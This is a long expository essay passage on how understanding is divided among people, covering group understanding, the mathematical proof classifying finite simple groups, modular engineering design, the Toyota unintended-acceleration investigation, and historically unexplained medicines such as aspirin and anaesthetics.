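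Levy concludes that people do use Goldman's evidence, but only to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones. This is convincing for bitter public disputes, where one side may be deliberately imitating the signs of expertise. It would be too pessimistic for eclipse predictions, which people can check by watching the sky, without trusting an astronomer.

### When specialists are laypeople too

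In *The Great Endarkenment* (2015), the philosopher Elijah Millgram argued that specialisation has put experts in the layperson's position. Each field has its own vocabulary, standards and ways of reasoning, which people in other fields can't follow. Yet many practical arguments draw on several fields. The case for building a dam might rest on geology, engineering, ecology and economics, and the geologist may be no better than anyone else at judging the economist's forecasts. Nobody can then assess the whole argument, and mistakes are likely to build up where it passes from one field to another. Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when experts try to settle a question in somebody else's field, and experts who do this are often unreliable. Levy thinks laypeople do something very similar when they choose between experts.

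Millgram hoped for better translation between fields. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen doubted that this would be enough, because no one has time to follow every argument even in translation. He distinguished between understanding an argument for oneself, choosing well whom to trust, and managing how different fields fit together. People often have to give up the first to do the other two.

Nguyen also argued that outsiders can't always choose experts well. In some fields they can use a simple test, such as whether an engineer's bridge stays up. In others, which he called cognitive islands, it takes expertise to recognise an expert. He thought moral and aesthetic judgement might be like this. Someone with poor judgement in such a field is liable to pick poor advisers, whose advice makes that judgement worse. Track records don't help, because an outsider can't tell which of the experts' past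 answers were right.

The dam is not a cognitive island, since everyone will notice if it bursts. But even if a good geologist vouched for the rock and a good economist vouched for the budget, there could still be nobody who knew how a fault in the rock would affect the repayment of the loan. Understanding of the dam would then be missing, not just divided among the experts.

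## Individual and collective understanding

An engineer tells a commuter that a footbridge is safe. If the engineer is competent and honest, the commuter has good reason to believe it, and most philosophers would say she knows it. But she couldn't say whether the bridge would still be safe if one of its cables snapped, so she doesn't understand why it is safe. Some philosophers conclude that people can pass on knowledge by telling each other things, but can't pass on understanding in the same way. If so, thousands of people could learn a result through the chains of trust that Hardwig described, while only the few who did the work understand it.

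### Can one person give another understanding?

Linda Zagzebski argued in 2008 that understanding "cannot be given to another person at all", except indirectly. A good teacher can recreate the conditions that produce understanding and hope the student will acquire it. Alison Hills took a similar view. In her account, someone who understands why something is so can follow an explanation of it, give the explanation in their own words, and work out what would follow in a similar but not identical case. The commuter gains none of these abilities from the engineer's assurance.

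Duncan Pritchard describes a boy whose father tells him that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The boy has no idea how wiring could start a fire, so Pritchard thinks he doesn't understand why the house burned down, even if he knows what his father told him. Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, doubts that the case separates understanding from knowledge so clearly. Someone in the boy's position might just as naturally say that he doesn't really *know* why the house burned down, or that he understands why it did but not how the fire started. It seems best to say that the boy understands very little. He can tell that sound wiring would have prevented the fire, but not that switching off the electricity would have too.

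Hazlett also reconstructs an argument for the view that telling can't convey understanding:

1. Understanding is an intellectual achievement.
2. Nothing that a person gets just by being told is an intellectual achievement.
3. So nobody can get understanding just by being told.

Critics reject both premises. Against the first, Hazlett describes someone who comes home to find a pillow in tatters and the dog nibbling on a scrap of it. They understand at once why the pillow is in pieces, but this is hardly an achievement. Against the second, critics point out that learning from an expert can be hard work, because the listener has to master the concepts, interpret what the expert says, and judge whether the expert is reliable and sincere. Nobody can understand something for another person, but the same is true of belief.

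In *Testifying Understanding* (2015), the philosopher Kenneth Boyd argues that people can acquire "easy" understanding directly from what others tell them, and that what is easy for an expert may not be easy for a beginner. He describes a baseball pitcher who deliberately throws four balls wide, which lets the batter walk to first base. A fan explains that this batter is excellent and the next one is poor. A listener who knows the rules can see straight away that the pitcher would have been less likely to do this if the next batter had been just as good, while someone who has never seen baseball may only have gained some facts to repeat.

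The commuter's case is similar. Suppose the engineer adds that the footbridge hangs from two cables, either of which could hold it up alone. The commuter can now say what would happen if one snapped, but the engineer practically told her the answer in that single sentence.

She still relies on the engineer for the fact about the cables. Malfatti (2021), in *Do We Deserve Credit for Everything We Understand?*, argues that this is normal, and that people depend on one another for understanding much as they do for knowledge. In one of her examples, Sherlock Holmes works out that a woman found strangled in a locked fourth-floor apartment was killed by an escaped orangutan that climbed in through the window. Watson follows and accepts this explanation, but he trusts Holmes that no other is better. Malfatti thinks that Watson understands the death, although most of the credit belongs to Holmes.

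This seems right. Watson can say that the woman would have lived if she had shut the window, as someone who understands her death should be able to. He wouldn't understand it if Holmes had been careless, but he wouldn't have knowledge either. Malfatti accepts that Watson had to follow the theory himself. That requirement is what remains of Zagzebski's view, and it makes understanding harder to pass on than knowledge. The engineer can tell almost anyone that the bridge is safe. Explaining the two cables takes a little longer, and explaining why the deck won't twist in a high wind might take a university course. So usually far more people learn a result than understand it.

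### Can a group understand what no member does?

If nobody can follow a whole explanation, perhaps the group that produced it understands it. People often say that groups understand things. In a second paper, *Group Understanding*, Boyd quotes a news report in which a neuroscientist credits a working group at the US National Institutes of Health with understanding how the culture of science enables harassment. He adds that laboratories give explanations no single member could have produced, and that people consult groups as they would an expert. He regards these as reasons to take the idea seriously, though not as proof.

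The simplest account is that a group understands something if most or all of its members do. Boyd objects with the case of two historians, one who thinks Rome fell because of barbarian invasions and another who thinks it fell because of corruption. He supposes that each cause would have been enough on its own, so each historian partly understands what happened. But the pair can't offer a consistent explanation, because each rejects the other's.

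Counting the members' beliefs one by one leads to another problem, which Boyd adapts from Philip Pettit's work on group belief. Suppose three investigators are trying to explain a house fire:

| | Faulty wiring helped cause it | Oily rags helped cause it | Both helped cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | yes | no | no |
| Joel | no | yes | no |
| Karim | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

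If the three vote on each cause separately and combine the results, they will blame both the wiring and the rags. If they vote on the complete explanation, they will reject it by two to one. Both procedures look reasonable, so counting the members' beliefs doesn't settle what the group believes, let alone what it understands.

Boyd prefers an account on which a group can understand something even if none of its members does. The difficulty is that understanding requires somebody to grasp how the reasons fit together, and it is hard to see how a group could do this if no member can. He compares it to pulling a man out of a river. Four friends hold the rope, and none of them could keep hold of it against the current alone, but together they grip it well enough to haul him in. By analogy, a group grasps an explanation when two conditions hold:

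- The group has the explanation and the reasons for it somewhere among its members.
- The members rely on one another, in that they recognise that they are contributing to a shared goal and could not reach it alone.

The reliance has to be mutual. If one student does a whole group project while the others watch, only that student understands it. Members of a very large laboratory don't all have to rely on each other directly, as long as their teams do.

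Boyd illustrates this with two car repair shops. At Dependable Autobody, specialists in engines, brakes and wheels pass each car along and trust each other's work. The specialists at Dysfunctional Autobody are just as skilled, but they distrust one another and keep rechecking everything. Suppose a car has an odd noise caused by a combination of faults in the brakes and the wheel alignment. Both shops can get rid of the noise, but Boyd thinks only Dependable Autobody could understand it, because its staff talk to each other and would discover how the two faults combine.

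If the mechanics in a shop discover that a car's noise comes from a brake fault and a wheel alignment fault together, one of them has presumably connected the two. The mechanic who explains the noise to the owner then understands it, even if she couldn't have repaired the brakes herself. If nobody connects the faults, the brake specialist fixes the brakes, the wheel specialist fixes the alignment, and the noise stops without anyone knowing why. The shop has then repaired the car, but it is hard to see what it has understood. Trust might make this outcome more likely, since a mechanic who takes her colleagues' work for granted has less reason to look at it.

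The case of the three greenhouse installers raises the same problem. Even if they trusted one another completely and tried together to explain the fuel bill, they could not do so until somebody combined what each of them knew.

Boyd considers the reply that a group may only *produce* understanding, which some individual then possesses. He answers that nobody at Dependable Autobody understands how to repair a whole car, so the understanding must belong to the shop. This assumes that there is a single understanding of the whole repair, but there may instead be several smaller ones, each belonging to a mechanic. Ludwig similarly argues in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* that solving a problem together requires several agents but no further agent beyond them, even if none of them could have solved it alone.

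In *Collective Understanding*, Delarivière (2020) proposes that to understand something is to have enough of the relevant abilities, with no inner act of grasping required. We credit Euclid with understanding geometry because of what he could do, even though nobody can look into his mind. Memorising a few correct answers isn't enough, because someone who has only memorised them will fail when the questions change. Groups clearly have abilities too, so the remaining question is when these belong to the group rather than to its members.

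He borrows his answer from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Something counts as an agent if we can usefully predict or explain its behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and aims. Delarivière imagines three groups taking the same exam:

- In the *Composite Class*, people chosen at random each add their own answers to one paper. The answers don't hang together, so it is no help to treat the class as a single thinker.
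- In the *Summative Class*, the members write down whatever most of them agree on. This class does answer like a single thinker, but "the class believes" is only shorthand for what most members believe.
- On the *Expert Planet*, every inhabitant does the job of one neuron in an expert's brain, and the planet fills in a gigantic exam paper. The inhabitants' own opinions about the subject play no direct part in the answers.

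Delarivière thinks the Expert Planet understands the subject, because every reason for crediting the human expert with understanding also applies to the planet. Ned Block, who devised a similar thought experiment about the population of China, thought it absurd to attribute a mind to such a system. Delarivière replies that anyone who agrees with Block should identify a relevant difference between people and neurons.

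Even if he is right about the planet, its inhabitants are very unlike scientists, because they contribute signals rather than what they believe and can explain. Delarivière allows for degrees between the two. In his account, the harder it is to trace what a group does back to what particular members think, the less the group's understanding can be reduced to theirs. Tracing the answers is easy if a group has a rule that one member answers the theoretical questions and another does the exercises. He leaves open whether any real group has an understanding of its own.

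### A proof too long for one person

The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in mathematics, is a real case on which to test these ideas. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations that leave a cube looking the same. A finite simple group can't be broken down into smaller groups, much as a prime number can't be factored into smaller numbers. According to the theorem, every finite simple group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions.

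Many mathematicians can understand what the classification of finite simple groups says, but not its whole proof. *Science beyond individual understanding* (Nielsen, 2008) reports that the proof took from 1955 to 1983 and filled about 500 journal articles by 100 mathematicians. Its length is usually estimated at more than 10,000 pages. Nielsen argues that it contains too many distinct deep ideas for one person to master. The human genome is different, because although nobody has memorised it, some people understand all the methods that scientists used to read it. Nielsen also contrasts the proof with Edwin Hubble's discovery in the 1920s that the universe is expanding. Hubble could learn everything he needed about telescopes, the analysis of starlight and relativity, so in a sense he understood his whole discovery.

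The proof still had many minor gaps and at least one serious one when mathematicians announced in 1983 that it was complete. Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work, believed that a colleague had dealt with a class of groups called quasithin groups, but the colleague's long manuscript was unfinished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled this gap in 2004 with a two-volume supplement of about 1,300 pages. In 2008, Nielsen wrote only that some people thought this had resolved the problem.

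The mathematicians of 1983 relied on one another as Boyd requires. They shared a goal and knew that none of them could reach it alone. But they lacked a proof for the quasithin groups, so they failed his other condition, that the group must have the reasons somewhere among its members. Boyd can therefore say that they did not yet understand why the theorem was true. Their reliance on one another did not reveal the gap, and it was partly why Gorenstein thought the proof was complete.

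On Delarivière's account, the mathematicians who know the proof look more like a group with a rule about who answers which question than like the Expert Planet. Someone with a question about one of the 500 articles can ask a specialist in that part. "Mathematicians understand the proof" is then shorthand for saying that each part has somebody who understands it.

Someone must still understand how the parts fit together, but this is easier with a proof than in a repair shop. Each part of a proof ends in a stated result, which the next part can use without repeating the argument. A mathematician who hasn't read most of the articles can therefore still check that the results together cover every finite simple group. This is a real understanding of how the proof works, and Gorenstein had a great deal of it, but he still wrongly thought that somebody had finished one of the parts.

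So between 1983 and 2004 some understanding of the proof was missing, although almost everyone thought it was only divided among specialists. If the supplement is correct and specialists can still explain every part, that understanding is divided now, but it may not stay that way. Gorenstein died in 1992, and many others who worked on the original proof have since died or retired. Their articles are still in libraries, but a hard article is of little use if nobody has the background to read it. Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, who started a simplified proof with Gorenstein, have continued it with other colleagues, partly so that younger mathematicians can learn it. Nielsen expected that no single person would be able to grasp even the simplified proof.

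### Mistaking other people's understanding for one's own

Gorenstein was wrong about what his colleagues had done, but people are also often wrong about how much they themselves understand. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, because writing the explanations had shown them how little they could explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. They found that it was much stronger for explanations than for the plots of films or for facts such as the names of capital cities.

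People can use an object often without understanding how it works. In 2006, Rebecca Lawson asked people to complete a sketch of a bicycle by adding the missing parts of the frame, the pedals and the chain. Some ran the chain around both wheels, which would make it impossible to steer. Experienced cyclists made fewer mistakes but still made some, as did people who had a real bicycle in front of them.

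One explanation is that people don't keep careful track of where their own understanding stops and other people's begins. Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb tested this in 2016 by describing unfamiliar natural phenomena, such as a rock that glows. They told some participants that scientists had explained the phenomenon and others that scientists did not yet understand it, but gave nobody an explanation. Those told that scientists understood the phenomenon rated their own understanding higher. The effect disappeared in a further experiment, in which participants were told that scientists had an explanation but were keeping it secret.

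The secrecy result suggests that people count an explanation as partly theirs if they could get access to it. This is somewhat sensible, since a person who can ask an expert is better placed than one who can't. Weber's streetcar passenger was content for much the same reason. But being able to ask is different from understanding, and the participants still couldn't say what would make the rock stop glowing. A driver's feeling that she more or less understands her car may come largely from knowing that mechanics do. That feeling is therefore weak evidence that she understands the car, and no evidence that the mechanics do.

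This could also happen when the apparent expert is a machine. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) warn that scientists who treat AI tools as trusted colleagues may come to think they understand more about the world than they do. They cite experiments in which people trusted AI more readily when a task seemed objective, when it was difficult, or when their workload was high. These conditions are common in research. The experiments measured only trust, so they support the idea that scientists may trust AI but don't show that this trust leads them to overestimate their understanding. Messeri and Crockett also discuss hopes that AI will find patterns that predict well but that humans can't understand. If a scientist felt that she understood such a pattern because her software could use it, she would be in a worse position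 than Sloman and Rabb's participants, who at least believed that some scientist could explain the rock.

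## Modular design in computers and cars

Engineers build large machines from parts whose insides they have never seen, much as a mathematician can use a colleague's theorem without rereading the proof. This works only if the parts affect one another in few and predictable ways. Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, tried to explain in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) why so many complex systems have parts like this.

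### Two watchmakers and a building

Simon imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each and whose customers keep phoning them. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable sub-assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. He has to complete 111 assemblies (100 + 10 + 1), but when the phone rings he loses only the assembly he is working on.

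Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a call each time either of them adds a part.

- Tempus has to add 1,000 parts in a row without a call. The chance of this is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so he needs about 23,000 attempts. An attempt lasts about 100 steps on average, which makes 2.3 million steps per watch.
- Hora has to add only ten parts in a row, and the chance of this is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent. He needs 1.1 attempts on average, at about 9.6 steps each. His 111 assemblies take about 1,174 steps.

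Hora is therefore nearly 2,000 times as fast. If each step took a minute and both men worked eight hours a day, Hora would finish a watch in two and a half days and Tempus in thirteen years. Simon's answer was 4,000 times. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, notes for an MIT course, explains that Simon compared the work each man loses per interruption when he should have compared the work lost per assembly. Most of Hora's attempts finish without interruption.

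The parable is about speed, and Hora presumably understands his whole watch. But his design would also let him hire apprentices who each knew how to make one sub-assembly. How much they would need to know about each other's work depends on what Simon called near-decomposability. A system is nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within each subsystem and only weakly between subsystems.

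His example was a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Thick walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. For a given difference in temperature, heat flows quickly between cubicles in the same room, but very slowly or not at all between cubicles in different rooms. Suppose one room has cubicles at 16, 20 and 24 degrees, and an identical room next door has cubicles at 8, 10 and 12. After a few hours, the cubicles in the first room will all be close to 20 degrees and those in the second close to 10, nearly unaffected by the other room. After several days, both rooms will be at about 15. Each room affects the other only through its average temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building.

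People can also check such a system one part at a time. Simon described a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who tried combinations blindly would need fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicked when it reached the right setting, he would need only about 500.

Simon thought nearly decomposable systems were common in nature because other complex systems rarely have time to evolve. Saltzer suggests the weather as a counterexample, and warns designers that the right way to divide a system can be very hard to find among thousands of plausible wrong ones.

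### Hiding the inside of a part

The software engineer David Parnas (1972) showed in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* that the choice of how to divide a program into modules matters even when the program is small. His example program makes an index of titles. It repeatedly moves the first word of each title to the end, so that "Expert Planet" also gives "Planet Expert", and lists all the results in alphabetical order.

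Most programmers would have divided this program by the order of its steps, with separate modules to read the titles, shift the words, alphabetise and print. But these modules all use the stored text directly, so everyone who writes one has to know exactly how the text is stored. If somebody changes how the characters are packed into memory, every module has to change. Parnas preferred to give the storage its own module. The other modules can use it to get, say, the third character of the second word of line five, and only its programmer needs to know how the text is stored. He called this approach *information hiding*, because each module hides a decision that somebody may later want to change. Its interface reveals as little as possible about how the module works.

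Both ways of dividing the work could produce the same running program. Parnas thought of a module as "a responsibility assignment rather than a subprogram". He judged that programmers could understand the step-by-step version only as a whole, but could understand the other version one module at a time. So how people describe a machine partly determines whether they can divide up the work of understanding it. A neural network may turn out to contain modules, but it comes with no such description of its weights.

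Parnas admitted a mistake in his own design. The interface of his word-shifting module specified a particular order for the shifted titles, which no other module needed. This ruled out a later version that produced them in alphabetical order from the start.

### From a key press to a letter on the screen

When someone presses the A key in a text editor, two metal contacts close and bounce for a few thousandths of a second. A chip in the keyboard waits for them to settle, then prepares a report containing the number 4, the standard code for a key in that position. The computer checks the keyboard for reports many times a second. When the report arrives, the processor interrupts the program it is running and switches to the operating system, which looks up the user's keyboard layout. Key 4 means "a" on an English layout and "q" on a French one. The operating system passes the letter to the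 editor, which adds it to the document and updates the screen.

| Engineers who work on | What they know | What they take on trust from below |
|---|---|---|
| The text editor | Where the letter goes in the document, and what to redraw | Letters arrive in the order in which the user typed them |
| The operating system | Which letter key 4 stands for, and which program should get it | Keyboard reports arrive complete, and the processor can resume a program exactly where it broke off |
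| The keyboard's program | How to tell a second press from a bounce | The contacts settle within the time that the switch maker states |
| The processor | How its circuits carry out every instruction in the manual | Each logic gate gives the right output in time |
| Logic gates | How to build a gate from a few transistors | Each transistor switches at the stated voltage |
| Transistors | How to form them in silicon | The supplier's silicon is as pure as the certificate says |

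As Saltzer notes, each instruction at one level expands into many steps at the level below. By the time the "a" appears on the screen, an enormous number of transistors have switched on and off, and nobody could follow them all or needs to. An operating system engineer who knows nothing about silicon can still say what would happen if the user chose a French keyboard layout.

The layers also make faults easier to locate. If a typed letter doesn't appear in the editor but does appear in other programs, the fault is probably in the editor. If a different keyboard works, the fault is probably in the old keyboard. An engineer can therefore work out whom to ask before she understands what went wrong.

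### Who vouches for the brakes

In most petrol cars, the brake pedal pushes a piston, which forces fluid through pipes to the wheels, where pads squeeze a disc. A booster makes the pedal easier to push, using the partial vacuum the engine creates as it draws in air. The engineers who design the system know how much pressure each wheel needs, but they rely on a supplier for the friction of the pads, on chemists for the fluid and on the engine's designers for the vacuum.

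Engineers don't have to rely on suppliers blindly. A specification states how much friction the brake pads must provide when hot, and the carmaker tests samples to check. "DOT 4" on a bottle of brake fluid refers to a US standard that requires fresh fluid to have a boiling point of at least 230 degrees Celsius, so a mechanic can choose any DOT 4 brand without knowing any chemistry. Design documents record why an engineer chose a thick brake disc, in case a successor considers a thinner one to save weight. If the documents don't answer a question, an engineer can phone the supplier, much as the programmers of the 1977 telephone switch went to George's office. The chain of people vouching for the brakes therefore usually ends with someone who ran a test, as Hardwig would have wanted.

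### Leaks, links and old code

An interface should hide whatever its users don't need to know, but details leak through. For example, a program can add up a large table of numbers row by row or column by column. The total is the same, but one way may take several times as long because the processor fetches neighbouring numbers from memory in batches. To find out why her program is slow, a programmer then has to learn about a layer she was supposed to be able to ignore.

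Other problems arise between parts that all work properly. The throttle controls how much air enters a car's engine, and when it is wide open, there is little vacuum for the brake booster. NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) reports that if a Toyota Camry's throttle is open by 35 degrees or more and the driver pumps the brake, the booster uses up its reserve of vacuum and the driver loses some or all of its help, although neither part has failed. In a demonstration at up to 30 miles per hour, a Camry in this condition could still slow down at the rate federal rules require, but only with 112 pounds of force on the pedal.

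In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems with two features. One is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and the operators can't easily see. The other is tight coupling, which means that one event leads to the next before anybody can step in.

Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while a light in the control room seemed to show that the valve was shut. The light was working, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. Unlike the throttle and the booster, some parts at Three Mile Island had failed, but the failures were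 small and caused damage in combination.

Other researchers replied that aircraft carriers and air traffic control are also complex and tightly coupled, yet run for years with few serious accidents. This shows that people can manage such systems well. It doesn't refute Perrow, who said only that an accident would happen eventually, but a claim with no time limit is hard to test.

Systems can also become harder to understand as they age. In *Overcomplicated* (2016), the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman argued that large systems grow by accretion. People build on old code instead of replacing it, because something else might depend on it, and eventually the people who wrote it leave. Saltzer repeats an unconfirmed report that a computer starting Windows 95 first went through much older stages, including the operating system DOS, and that some features of those stages were not used once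 Windows was running. Someone who found such a feature years later could easily think it was useless, remove it, and find that the computer no longer started. Arbesman recommended studying such systems as a naturalist studies wildlife, by collecting odd cases and looking for patterns. This is a sensible way to begin, though engineers need it only when they don't fully understand a system.

### Toyota's unintended acceleration

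Starting with the 2002 Camry, Toyota replaced the mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the throttle with sensors, a computer and a motor. Some drivers complained that their cars had sped up by themselves. In 2009 and 2010, Toyota recalled nearly eight million vehicles in the United States because floor mats could trap the pedal or the pedal itself could stick. Many people suspected the electronics too. At the request of Congress, the road safety regulator investigated with NASA's help.

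NASA found that 3,054 of the 9,698 complaints of this kind between 2000 and 2010 concerned Toyotas. Complaints rose after publicity, but did not consistently rise when a model got the new throttle. Its engineers examined more than 280,000 lines of software for the 2005 Camry and found no way it could open the throttle without leaving a fault code. In one faulty pedal they found a tin whisker, a thin crystal that had grown between two contacts and partly short-circuited them. In theory, a second fault of exactly the right kind could then have opened the throttle, but they saw no sign of this happening on the road. They concluded that the electronics were unlikely to have caused the large throttle openings that drivers described, but added that the lack of proof did not rule this out.

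Others reported NASA's findings less cautiously. When he released the study in February 2011, the transport secretary, Ray LaHood, announced, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas" (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2019). Edmunds' *NASA Says Vehicle Electronic Throttles Safe* says NASA thought the most likely reason was human error. NASA had actually written that pressing the wrong pedal causes some of these events, and that the available data can't show how many. People who relied on these accounts therefore got a firmer conclusion than the engineers had reached, and they had little chance to check it. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a safety watchdog, complained that the regulator had made it extremely difficult for outside experts to find out how the study had reached its conclusions.

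Engineers working for people who were suing Toyota later spent about 18 months with the code. One of them, Michael Barr, testified in October 2013 at an Oklahoma trial about a fatal crash in a 2005 Camry. According to Yoshida (2013), in *Toyota Case*, this was the first of several hundred such cases in which a jury heard extensive testimony from experts on this kind of software. The slides by Barr, in *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, accuse Toyota of misinforming NASA, and list several things that NASA got wrong:

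| | What NASA believed | What Barr reported |
|---|---|---|
| Error correction in the main processor's memory | Present | Absent |
| Backup copies of critical values | Always kept | Missing for some, including the throttle setting |
| Peak use of the stack, a memory area for temporary data | 41% | At least 94% |

A fault can flip a single bit of memory from 0 to 1. The software consisted of 24 tasks, all of which were supposed to keep running. One flipped bit could stop the task that calculated how far to open the throttle, which Barr called Task X. The same task contained all five of the fail-safe modes that NASA had described. In a road test of what would happen if Task X stopped, a car with a set speed of 68 miles per hour went past 90, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds.

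This software was far from what Parnas had recommended. Barr cites NASA's count of more than 11,000 global variables, which many parts of a program can read or change. He also points out that 24 tasks, each either running or stopped, have more than 16 million (2²⁴) combinations, and that each combination can occur in thousands of driving situations. If the tasks had been as separate as the dials on Simon's clicking safe, engineers could have tested them one at a time.

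A second chip monitored the main processor. Toyota's supplier, Denso, wrote the chip's software and did not give Toyota a copy, and a Toyota engineer testified that the company had not reviewed its design. NASA didn't see it either. Taking a supplier's part on trust is normal, and Denso's engineers presumably understood their chip as well as Toyota's understood the main program. But only someone who understood both could say whether the chip would respond if Task X stopped. Barr's team, which read the two programs together, may well have been the first to understand how they interacted.

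The jury found against Toyota. The parties then settled, so the jurors never decided on any further punishment (Safety Research & Strategies, 2013). But the verdict didn't establish what had happened in the car. In a statement quoted in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), Barr claimed that his team had found the malfunction that NASA had looked for without success. He was more careful in his slides, where he wrote that he could not identify the specific defects with complete certainty because restarting the car removes the evidence. Koopman (2014), another of the plaintiffs' experts, argued that 150 feet of skid marks implied that the throttle was open while the driver was braking.

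Sceptics argue that Barr's account has a problem whichever pedal the driver was pressing when Task X supposedly stopped. If she was pressing the accelerator, moving her foot to the brake should have triggered the monitor chip, which closes the throttle when the main processor misses a change in braking. If she was already braking, the chip might not have acted until she fully released the pedal, but the throttle should have been nearly closed anyway. Barr says in his slides that the chip's check was not fully reliable, and that the same memory fault could have both stopped the task and opened the throttle. It is possible that the check failed or that one fault had both effects, but nobody has shown that either happened.

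The Camry is therefore a less reassuring example of ordinary technology than it seems. Thousands of people drove one every day, and perhaps nobody could have told them what would happen if one of its 24 software tasks stopped. However, the software was written in a language people could read, and a small team worked out the answer in a year and a half. The team could not recover what was in the crashed car's memory on the day of the crash.

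## Mystery as ignorance in a person, a community or a species

Few Camry owners could have explained their car's software, yet most didn't think of the car as mysterious. People use "mysterious" for at least three kinds of ignorance. A thing can be mysterious to one person who doesn't understand it, to a community in which no one understands it, or to a species whose members could never understand it. Evidence that something is mysterious in one of these senses may not be evidence that it is mysterious in another.

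### One person's ignorance

In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, argued that mystery is a matter of what a person doesn't know, so a thing can be mysterious to somebody but not in itself. He was drawing on the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who had warned against the "mind projection fallacy", the mistake of treating one's own uncertainty as a property of the world. Suppose a dealer glances at a card and lays it face down. The other players should think there is a one in four chance that it is a heart, while the dealer knows whether it is. The probability describes what the players know rather than a property of the card.

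Yudkowsky's main example is vitalism, the theory that a special force sets living things apart from dead matter. An anatomist two centuries ago knew that the hand contains muscles, but had no idea why they move and a lump of clay doesn't. Saying that a vital force moved them felt like an explanation, but it would have fitted anything the muscles did, so the anatomist couldn't use it to predict whether a working muscle gives off heat or absorbs it. In Yudkowsky's view, the vitalists mistook a gap in their own knowledge for an ingredient of living bodies.

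Yudkowsky also accused the vitalists of being proud of this gap in their understanding. The physicist Lord Kelvin had written that the influence of life on matter was "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry hitherto entered on". Yudkowsky made fun of "infinitely", but "hitherto" limits the claim to inquiries made so far. Read strictly, the sentence says only that none of them had come close to an explanation. That is a claim about missing understanding, and it was roughly true. Kelvin then went further and wrote that the growth of plants from seeds was infinitely different from any possible result of atoms coming together by chance. This is closer to saying that no physical explanation was possible, and later biology gives good reason to reject it.

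Yudkowsky is right that muscles didn't change when biochemists worked out how they contract, but his argument leaves a lot unanswered when everyone is ignorant. A player who wants to know what a face-down card is can ask a dealer who has looked at it. If the dealer hasn't looked, the uncertainty is still in people's minds, but there is nobody to ask. If the card is glued to the table, they may never find out. The argument applies equally in all three situations, so people can't use it to tell which one they are in.

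He did take some encouragement from history, in which many supposedly impenetrable questions have turned out to have ordinary answers. This record is impressive but one-sided. It includes only the questions that somebody has solved, so it can't show how many others will never be answered.

Even for one person, ignorance tends to feel like a mystery only when asking doesn't help. Weber's streetcar passenger could have learned how the streetcar worked by asking, but the audience at a magic show can't learn how a trick works that way, because the magician understands it and refuses to explain it.

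### Medicines and food that nobody could explain

For most of the twentieth century, nobody knew how aspirin works, including doctors and chemists. Felix Hoffmann, a chemist at Bayer in Germany, made the first pure sample on 10 August 1897. According to *Novel Applications of NSAIDs*, the company tested it on animals and began to sell it in 1899. *The mechanism of action of aspirin* recounts that the pharmacologist John Vane discovered what it does in the body in 1971. Aspirin blocks an enzyme called cyclooxygenase, which the body uses to make prostaglandins, and these cause inflammation, pain and fever.

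Those doctors and chemists knew enough to make aspirin and to predict that it would bring down a fever, but they couldn't explain why the same drug should also ease pain and upset the stomach. Vane's discovery connected these effects, because prostaglandins also help to protect the stomach lining. Later researchers found that aspirin blocks the enzyme in platelets, the blood cells that start clots, which according to *Aspirin* is why the drug makes clots less likely. Someone who knew this could work out that a drug that left the stomach's prostaglandins alone should relieve pain with less damage to the stomach, and chemists later designed drugs on this principle.

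The mystery may not have ended in 1971. *Mechanism of action, potency and efficacy* identifies at least five biochemical pathways that aspirin can affect, and concludes that how it works is "still unclear". But researchers are much less ignorant than they were in 1950, when nobody knew of any mechanism. They now know of several and are unsure how much each one matters.

General anaesthesia has puzzled people since the nineteenth century. In 1846, the dentist William Morton publicly gave ether to a patient in Boston while a surgeon removed a growth from the patient's neck. Around 1900, Hans Meyer and Charles Overton independently noticed that the more easily an anaesthetic dissolves in olive oil, the less of it is needed. The rule also fits later drugs. Halothane, for example, is roughly 150 times as soluble in oil as nitrous oxide and roughly 140 times as strong. Many researchers concluded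 that anaesthetics work by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells. In 1984, however, Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that anaesthetics also block a protein from fireflies, with no fat present, at about the concentrations that make animals unconscious. The membrane explanation was therefore probably wrong, even though the rule behind it predicted doses accurately.

Many anaesthetics act on particular proteins in nerve cells, but researchers still disagree about how this leads to loss of consciousness. Anaesthetists do their job safely because they know in detail how patients respond to different doses. They measure the strength of a gas by the concentration at which half of patients don't move when a surgeon makes a cut. An anaesthetist who can say what would happen if she halved the dose understands something important about her patient, even if she can't say what would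 happen if a protein the drug acts on had a different shape.

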